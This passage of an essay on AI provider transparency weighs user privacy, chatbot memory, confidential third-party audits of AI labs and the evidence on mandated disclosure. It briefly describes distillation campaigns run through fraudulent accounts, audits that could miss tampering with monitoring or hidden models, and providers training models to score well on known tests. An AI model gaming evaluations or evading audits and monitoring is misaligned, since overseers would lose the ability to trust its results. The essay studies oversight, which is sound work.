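The provider would still have far more money and data. Schneier's 2013 essay *The Battle for Power on the Internet* argues that scattered groups adopt new technology faster, but that large institutions eventually use it more effectively because they have more power for it to magnify. The essay also calls for transparency and oversight of institutions, and Brin welcomed it as a sign that Schneier was moving toward his view. But Schneier had already asked for open government in 2008, so this wasn't much of a concession.

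Pooling is a good reason to let users obtain their data and publish what they find, but not a reason to give them less privacy. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study chose to give their chats to researchers and could have refused.

### What suits the relationship

Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, offers a reason for unequal disclosure that doesn't depend on comparing power. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people should gather and share information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. She does not equate privacy with secrecy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she lists five things that define a flow of information: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, such as consent, confidentiality, a warrant or reciprocity.

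Reciprocity is therefore only one possibility. In her 2007 essay, Nissenbaum writes that it belongs to friendship but not to the relationship between patient and physician. Medicine relies on confidentiality because people with a stigmatised illness may otherwise avoid treatment, which harms them and, if the illness is infectious, others. This explains Schneier's example of the doctor better than power does, since a billionaire may have far more power than her doctor and still have no reason to ask him to undress.

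Some people owe openness in return, but about different matters. Clients expect to know their lawyers' qualifications, and voters expect to know how their representatives vote. By analogy, a provider would owe its users information about how it tests its models and handles their chats, but its engineers could keep their medical histories private.

Contextual integrity would not forbid every report from a provider to an authority, since Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may pass patients' details to public health officials to contain a disease. She agrees with Brin that people are harmed when a camera replaces passers-by and they can no longer see who is watching them. She counts this as a change in the terms on which information flows, even in a public street.

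Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms are new. Critics call it conservative because it starts from established practice, and Nissenbaum partly agrees. She treats a breach of an established norm as a warning, then weighs the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She acknowledges that some norms may have become established because they suit the powerful.

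Even in 2007 she found web search difficult because it wasn't clear what kind of setting it was, and a chatbot is harder still. The woman asking about a lump in her neck could be doing something like consulting a doctor, using a search engine or writing in a diary, and people expect different treatment in each case. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a survey of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. If that holds more widely, a provider's good reputation would not make up for weak safeguards.

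Memory can also carry information from one setting to another, even if the information never leaves the company. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers a user who shares health details to get advice and later finds them available in a professional context. A rule against selling data to outsiders would not prevent this. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark that varied which personal details the norms allowed for a given task and recipient. At worst, leading models broke these norms for 69% of the details, though newer models have since replaced them.

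Memory may change information as well as move it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated by February 2026. A language model classified about 21% of the conversations as containing personal health data. ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memories without an explicit request, and it sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. OpenAI's newer memory system, which it calls "dreaming", draws on many conversations in the background.

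### When only one side remembers

People forget most of what they tell each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that with AI services, only the user loses this protection. They define "memory power asymmetry" as an imbalance in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and connect the history of a relationship far better than the other. The user was present for that whole history, so the company can have this advantage without hiding anything from her.

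Dorri and Zwick describe several ways a company can use its AI's memory to gain power over a user. The AI can bring up a selected episode just as she is making a decision. The company can quote old conversations against her when she disputes a refused loan. She may come to rely on the service's memory and find it hard to leave, while the company builds a detailed picture of her fears, temptations and money troubles.

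Dorri and Zwick expect a moderate amount of memory to help users and a large amount to harm them. Their paper is conceptual and tests none of its claims, but they suggest an experiment comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years.

They also assume that the user can't reconstruct the history without the AI's help. That is too strong for today's chatbots, since users can usually scroll through old chats or download a copy. A copy would help the woman in Ohio if the provider misquoted her, but much less if the provider had inferred from years of chats what frightens her, because she can't compare her history with millions of others or see how the service selects what to mention.

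### Privacy for users, disclosure by providers

On this view, users mainly need limits on what providers may do, and those limits shouldn't depend on users' consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that better privacy notices can't fix the notice-and-consent model, because it assumes people can understand everything relevant to their choice. She wants rules for each context on what information websites may collect, whom they may share it with and under what conditions. Dorri and Zwick would add time limits on stored conversations, separate memories for areas such as health and finance, and explicit consent before a company uses information from one area in another.

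Dorri and Zwick would require providers to show users what a service remembers and why it mentioned a past conversation, and to let them challenge or delete a memory. They also want independent auditors to inspect how companies use these memories, including by checking the logs of who accessed them.

Schneier's demands go beyond personal data. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that an AI system can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. He argued that companies keep these trade-offs secret and ask the public to trust them, when they should disclose their choices and the consequences. He also called for a "public option", an alternative to models that for-profit companies control.

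Some evidence about a provider's conduct is also private information about its users. To judge whether OpenAI was right to report someone to the police, an outsider might have to read that person's chats. Publishing the chats to hold the company to account would expose the user, so a disclosure rule for providers also has to settle who may read such records and what those readers may reveal.

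## The case for confidential inspection

An outsider who wants to know whether a provider's safeguards work may need documents that also show how to bypass them. Some supporters of strict oversight therefore want most details kept confidential. They propose that a few qualified people inspect the material and tell everyone else what they concluded.

### What providers want to protect

In 2026 several providers complained about distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can distil them without permission and save much of the cost of research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That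 is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look suspicious. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says the danger goes beyond lost business, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop bioweapons or attack computer systems. OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and describing "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In April, Mahmood told the same committee that Google and xAI had made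 such accusations too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is more cautious and wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account because the company keeps the underlying records private. It says it identified the three firms with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also traced some accounts to individual researchers, which it could do only because it can monitor its users so closely.

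Even if the accusations are entirely true, they justify only some kinds of secrecy. A provider worried about distillation has good reason to hide a model's full reasoning and to check who opens accounts. It has much less reason to hide how many serious incidents it has had, since that number wouldn't help anyone copy the model.

Theft is a broader worry, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Companies also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or nuclear weapons. Even the answer key to a biosecurity test can contain information that nobody should publish.

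Providers also spend heavily on data and training methods, and would have less reason to if the law made them give the results to competitors. An auditor who works for two rivals might carry ideas from one to the other.

Inspection can also threaten users' privacy. An auditor who examines chat logs might read what the woman in Ohio asked ChatGPT about a lump in the neck. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats for The New York Times's lawsuit, the company objected on privacy grounds, though it also had its own interest in resisting.

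### What computer security teaches about secrecy

Computer security experts have argued about similar claims for decades. "Security by obscurity" is their critical term for relying on a secret design to keep a system safe. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole its design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask how far this lesson applies to AI.

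Security researchers accept that hiding how a well-built system works can slow an attacker down. Depending on that secrecy is dangerous, though, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and secrecy reduces the number of well-meaning people who might find it before an attacker does. Researchers therefore usually report a flaw to the company privately, allow time for a repair and then publish.

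This practice weakens the argument that providers must never describe how their safeguards fail. If a filter stops working once people understand it, a patient attacker will probably get past it by trial and error. The argument supports a delay better than permanent silence. But a delay helps only if the provider can repair the fault in that time, and faults in AI models can be hard to repair. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for this reason.

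Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish its weights. A cipher with a public design still has a secret key, and weights resemble the key in that whoever obtains them can use the model. The principle fits distillation even less well, because the copier uses the service much as a customer would, only on a far larger scale and under false names, rather than breaking in.

Training data is the hardest case. A software company can usually publish its program without its customers' data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so an outsider can't fully examine the model without that data. Publishing it may expose the people in it, and removing their names protects them poorly, since researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous records from AOL and Netflix. The case for showing training data to a few inspectors is therefore much stronger than the case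 for publishing it.

Tests create another difficulty that Hall and colleagues do not find in ordinary security. A company that knows how others will measure its model can train it to score well without otherwise improving it. Some test questions therefore have to stay secret from the provider as well as the public. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' questions without consent.

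On trade secrets, Hall and colleagues reply that the security industry gave the same warnings about innovation and that growing openness does not appear to have crippled it. This is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter for AI, because the precedent is for opening some parts of a system. Companies often use publicly tested encryption inside products whose wider design they keep secret.

### Self-reporting and outside inspection

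If some material has to stay secret, someone still has to check it. In the weaker version of confidential oversight, the provider checks it internally and publishes a report, such as a system card. The provider's employees know the model best and can examine everything without exposing it to outsiders. But the provider also chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and loses money if it delays a release.

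Brundage and colleagues use Boeing as a warning. The US aviation regulator had let the company certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The surveys show how hard it can be for employees to check their own employer, though they don't show what caused the crashes.

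*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes how California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify what the companies say.

Outsiders need private access partly because a company's most dangerous system may not be public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and perhaps never to release some. Researchers with ordinary accounts can't test these internal systems. Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", in which a company gives cleared staff and relevant government agencies information about such a system's abilities, test results and safeguards.

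### What a confidential audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors, is the most detailed plan for the stronger version, in which qualified outsiders see the secret material. It proposes that independent auditors check providers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against company policies, regulations and industry standards. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

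Proposals for confidential inspection borrow much of their design from financial audit. A company writes its own accounts, and an auditor with access to its private records says whether investors can rely on them. A system card corresponds to the accounts, and the provider's safety measures, security and records of computing use correspond to the internal controls that are supposed to keep the accounts accurate.

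The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A provider may guard its public chatbot well while its employees use a stronger version with fewer limits. It may also have a secure website but store its model weights carelessly.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access lets the auditor examine its weights, internal values and architecture. Auditors may also need outside-the-box access to related material, such as training data, source code and logs.

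| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors would see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Hidden systems, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to several systems, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
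| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, any relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography |

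Suppose a provider says it releases only models that have passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. At level 1, auditors could run some tests of their own and read the provider's rule, but would largely take the provider's word that employees follow the rule. At level 2, they would repeat a sample of the provider's tests and read the records of the release decision. At level 3, they would watch the provider make these decisions. At level 4, several independent teams would also check the computer hardware for signs of undisclosed models.

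Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and cited a few early examples, including a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

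The company's board and senior executives would receive the auditors' full report, and in some cases regulators would too. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. Everyone else, including the public, would get only a standard summary of what the auditors examined, at which level, and what they concluded. If the company wrote its own summary, the auditor would state whether it was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

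An audit's conclusions would also expire when the system changed significantly. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An expiry rule would stop a provider from relying on an old result, but it wouldn't give the auditor a better test for the new system.

### Trusting the auditor

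A person who reads only the summary can't check it against the evidence, so the woman in Ohio would have to trust the auditor instead of OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat it. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the energy firm Enron collapsed.

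That board has not made financial audits fully reliable. Its inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. According to Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's sign-offs give way to evidence anyone can check*, Nvidia told the US securities regulator in December 2026 that the sign-offs on its controls, both its own and those of the accounting firm PwC, could not be relied on.

Many people also think a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A level 1 AI audit provides even less, because it can't detect deliberate concealment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. People will learn little about these companies from the word "audit" unless they also know the auditors' level of access.

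Even a thorough audit can only measure a company against some standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that regulations contain few substantive safety requirements and often just require a company to have a policy. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a weak policy.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may also be lenient with companies they depend on. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have cost the firm far more than the audit fee. AI evaluators often depend on providers for money and access to future models, and can lose both by publishing unwelcome findings.

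Because there are few frontier companies, auditors will find it harder to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six providers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

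They would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the companies they inspect and require a waiting period for people moving between auditors and providers. But they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in these companies. People also move between policy work and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

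Insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues require such an arrangement at level 3 but don't say which is best. A trial in Gujarat, India, gives the idea some support. Pollution auditors there reported more accurately after factories lost the power to choose and pay them, among other changes.

Some critics and supporters of auditing have interests of their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, but runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain work from the plan. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to let people outside the AI and auditing industries set the standards, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for the oversight body's board.

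### Danger and embarrassment

A provider can use the same confidentiality terms to hide instructions for making a weapon and a test that it failed through carelessness. Providers now have considerable influence over when outsiders test their models, what the outsiders examine and what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too dangerous to release, but think this explains only part of what companies leave out.

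Their own plan could also hide some embarrassing facts, because it lets a provider fix problems before the auditor's results come out. This gives the provider a reason to cooperate and may protect users sooner. But if the public summary describes only the repaired system, users may never learn that the provider released a faulty one.

An auditor can check a provider's redactions by reading the full text. METR has done this for one provider's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. It had access only because the provider agreed to share the full document.

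Some facts shouldn't need redacting. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors. Publishing an assessor's name, how long the work took and what access the company allowed would not help anyone copy a model or build a weapon, and it would not expose a user's chats.

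## Does forcing organisations to disclose change what they do?

A law could force AI providers to publish facts they now withhold, such as who assessed their models and how often serious incidents occur. Supporters of such laws usually want to inform readers, but they also expect companies to behave better when they have to reveal their conduct. Governments have had the same hope for decades in lending, medicine, food and pollution, where they have used mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give specified information to the public, customers or an authority. The results have been mixed, and the most famous success has looked much weaker since 2019.

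### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, are the best-known sceptics. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The two had made the argument earlier in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010). They object to laws that give a standard package of facts to an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar decision and expect a good choice, though they do not deny that information can help people.

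Lending should be a fair test of mandatory disclosure, because the US Congress debated its truth-in-lending law for eight years before passing it in 1968. The law requires lenders to state the cost of a loan as an annual percentage rate. Borrowers became more aware of this rate, but most misread it as a percentage of the original loan rather than of the shrinking balance. Someone who borrows $1,000 at 10% and repays it monthly over a year pays about $55 in interest, but a borrower who misreads the rate this way expects to pay $100.

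Results in medicine are similar. One study of conversations between doctors and patients found that only 9% of decisions met its criteria for a fully informed choice. Patients asked simple questions immediately after careful teaching commonly answer only a third to a half correctly.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these failures are inherent in mandatory disclosure because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the right facts in the right quantity. The company must interpret the rule, collect the data and present it fairly. The reader must then notice, read, understand and use the information. If six such steps each had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

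Better writing can't fix the whole problem, because a person who could manage one clear notice still receives hundreds. Lawmakers also tend to respond to each new scandal by requiring another disclosure, so even a simple label gets longer over time.

Some disclosures also hurt the people they are meant to protect. An American court may strike out an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a company that gave customers the correct form can argue that it hid nothing. Comcast, a cable company, told customers in its fine print that they had 30 days to opt out of compulsory arbitration. The few who read this and opted out kept their right to sue, but all customers shared the cost of the lawsuits.

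Other scholars think the pair go too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* argues more specifically that the test of success should depend on the aim. A static disclosure helps people choose among the products already on sale, while a dynamic one pushes sellers to improve them. Most of the evidence on lending and medicine concerns what borrowers and patients understood. It is strong evidence against static disclosure, but a company might still improve its product because it fears a few attentive readers.

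### Access without control

Even experts can find disclosures hard to use. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten reasons why looking inside an algorithmic system may not be enough to govern it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system but could not say precisely what had gone wrong. Code and training data can also become outdated, because many systems keep changing.

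A company can comply with a disclosure rule by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important part. Even a damning fact may achieve little if the company can live with the embarrassment. Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. Ananny and Crawford want overseers to study how software, staff, customers and institutions work together, not only the code. *Transparent to whom* reaches the related conclusion that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

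The photo app shows that access may not be enough to find a fault, but outsiders with no access would have done no better than Google's engineers. The argument about power is harder to answer, because a provider that publishes an unflattering incident report and keeps all its customers has little commercial reason to change.

### When readers and companies respond

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, accept much of this criticism. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they analysed eighteen policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. But they think disclosure can work under certain conditions.

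In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe those conditions as a cycle. A law produces new information, a user takes it in and acts on it, and the discloser notices and responds. In the simplest case, a diner sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window and eats next door, and the owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen.

A disclosure policy can change behaviour without achieving its aims. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to buy biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease, one of the aims of the labelling law.

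Users respond to disclosed information when it serves a goal they already have, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and makes sense to them. They also need a choice. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work made little difference, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions. The organisations that disclose must notice the response, interpret it correctly and be able to act. A cereal company that loses customers over sugar may blame a competitor's advertising, and a car maker needs three or four years to redesign a car.

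Hospital errors meet almost none of the conditions that make disclosure effective. Few people witness an error, it takes an expert to tell one from unavoidable harm, and patients mostly go to the hospital their doctor or insurer chooses. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and reported that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. States that required hospitals to disclose errors saw little improvement.

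Companies sometimes respond to disclosure rules before anyone has read what they disclose. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the government first published their figures. This counts against the sceptics' argument, which relies heavily on how few people read disclosures. But it isn't clear evidence that disclosure works, since some firms only changed how they estimated their emissions, and others may have switched to chemicals they didn't have to report.

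The results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fit the cycle, because the highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which can move large contracts to other providers.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years the standard example of successful forced disclosure was the hygiene grades in restaurant windows in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. The county passed a grading law within a month, and it took effect in January 1998. Inspectors still marked restaurants on a 100-point checklist, but they now converted the result to an A, B or C on a card. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card at once, while others left the choice to the owner for some months.

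Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections to tax records for 13,544 restaurants and estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, because higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more generous. They compared the change in food-related illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and with the change in other digestive disorders, which restaurants don't cause. They concluded that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

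The paper, published in 2003, became very influential. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider conceded that the grades seemed to have worked, because anyone can understand a single letter. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and New York City set aside $3.2 million for it, raising its food safety budget by roughly 19%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

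Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of grading in and around Seattle, and had not set out to overturn the Los Angeles result. They found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which health officials linked to contaminated eggs. It peaked around 1994 and was declining when Los Angeles introduced the grades. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not introduce grades.

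| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern Californian counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998. This produced an estimated fall in hospital admissions of roughly a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles. The effect also disappeared when they dropped the original model's assumption that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend over time.

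In their 2019 reply, which has the same title as the reanalysis, Jin and Leslie defend the original comparison with the whole of California. They concede that the decline is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Such a spillover is possible for 1998 and 1999, because some restaurant chains operate across county lines. But it can't explain the fall before 1998, when nobody in Los Angeles had seen a grade card, and it is an odd explanation for a steeper drop in the county without grades.

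Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners probably responded to the cards, and restaurants probably worked for better grades, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the grades had effects, but their effectiveness is unproven. This also weakens the general case for disclosure, because *Full Disclosure* had treated Los Angeles as its model of a simple, well-timed policy.

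Evidence from San Francisco supports the first half of the cycle. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a collaboration with the review site Yelp, which began showing the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with the others, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. The city was already collecting the scores, so the change came from showing them to people deciding where to eat.

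A grade's reliability also depends on the inspector. The Transparency Policy Project notes signs that inspectors grew more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A restaurant that loses 5% of its revenue when it gets a B has an incentive to argue with the inspector as well as to clean the kitchen.

### Payments to doctors

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give doctors, including meals, travel, consulting fees and research money. The reports disclose conflicts of interest, which are harder to use than a grade. The original rules exempted payments under $10 unless they totalled more than $100 in a year. The government has published the reports since 2014 in a searchable database called Open Payments.

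To use the database, a patient has to know that it exists, look up her doctor and decide whether a $20 lunch from a drug company could have affected a prescription. If she thinks it did, she has to raise it with the doctor or find another. The database shows how much drug companies paid her doctor, but she needs to know whether she is taking the right drug.

In an older experiment that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, researchers wrote to members of health plans to explain how the plans paid their doctors, then telephoned them, quizzed them and went over the points again. Knowledge improved greatly, but most members still could not answer more than half of the questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite research on advisers who reveal a conflict of interest and then feel freer to give biased advice because they have warned the client. Neither finding is about the Sunshine Act itself,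 but both are reasons to doubt that patients will make it work.

Other readers, such as journalists and hospitals, are better placed to use the records. A journalist can search for the doctors who receive the most, and a hospital can check its own staff. A doctor who expects either to look may turn down a speaking fee, just as the manufacturers promised to cut pollution before their figures were published. But a fall in payments would not be enough to show that the law works, because patients benefit only if doctors prescribe differently. A proper test would compare prescriptions by doctors under a disclosure rule with those by similar doctors outside it.

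### Privacy notices

Privacy notices take more effort to read than hygiene grades and are less useful to the reader. The closest measurement in the sceptics' article is of online contract terms, which reach people in the same way. About one visitor in 1,000 opened the terms before agreeing to them, and the median time on the page was 29 seconds. The pages averaged over 2,000 words, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider estimate that a person can read fewer than 150 words in that time, or about 7% of the text. In a less formal test, a software site called PC Pitstop hid a $1,000 offer in a licence agreement, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before somebody claimed it.

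People may take more interest in what happens to their private messages than in a software licence. But a woman who wants to ask ChatGPT about a lump in her neck meets the privacy policy when she wants an answer to something else, and she can't negotiate it, so she is unlikely to act on what it discloses. OpenAI is also unlikely to change its practices in response to her, because it learns nothing from her reaction if she reads the policy and stays, and if she leaves, it can't tell why.

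Privacy policies give customers little useful advice, but they are more useful to people who read them for a living. The researchers who examined ChatGPT's memories, for example, could compare them with OpenAI's written statements. A written promise also gives a regulator or a court something to enforce. Customers can benefit indirectly when someone else catches a company breaking its policy.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

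The EU's Digital Services Act, which predates the laws written for AI itself, is the closest case to AI. It covers technology companies whose systems change constantly and whose records contain a lot of other people's private information. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Act's demands as transparency about how algorithms moderate and recommend content. Under the Act, some readers get more detail than others.

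When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must generally give the user its reasons and send a copy of them, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. Anyone can count the decisions by platform, by stated reason and by whether software made them. But the platform writes each entry, and the entry does not include the post, so a reader can't judge whether the decision was right. The database also leaves out harmful posts that the platform never acted on.

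Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that the largest platforms do not publish, to study risks to society in the EU. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding for the work, show that the data will be secure and publish the results free of charge. If a national regulator approves the application, the platform has 15 days to object, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that objects must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

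This design avoids several of the sceptics' objections. The reader is a specialist who asked for particular data, so there is no standard package to ignore. The platform has to respond to the regulator even if it would lose no customers by refusing. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* gives some reason to prefer pressure from a regulator. It reviewed case studies of laws that require environmental disclosure and found that the laws often failed, but that those relying on legal consequences did better than those relying on persuasion or markets.

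A researcher can ask only for data that she has reason to believe exists, and the platform knows its own records far better than she does. The trade-secret objection could cause long delays, and old data may describe a recommendation system that the company has since replaced. The share of requests that regulators grant is a poor measure of success on its own, because a high approval rate could mean either that platforms are cooperating or that researchers have learned to ask only for what nobody will contest. Better measures would be how long the data took to arrive and whether any platform changed its system after the findings came out.

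### Labels for AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people use AI better when they can see how good it is. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, on whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, a participant could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned about ten cents for every correct answer.

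Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be correct about 55% of the time.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer from a system picked at random | Chance from a system with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
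| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The score should matter most in the middle row, where using an AI system is a mistake without the score but likely to be worthwhile if the system scores high. In the bottom row, three of the four high-scoring systems are bad, so even a high-scoring system is worse than an average person's own judgement.

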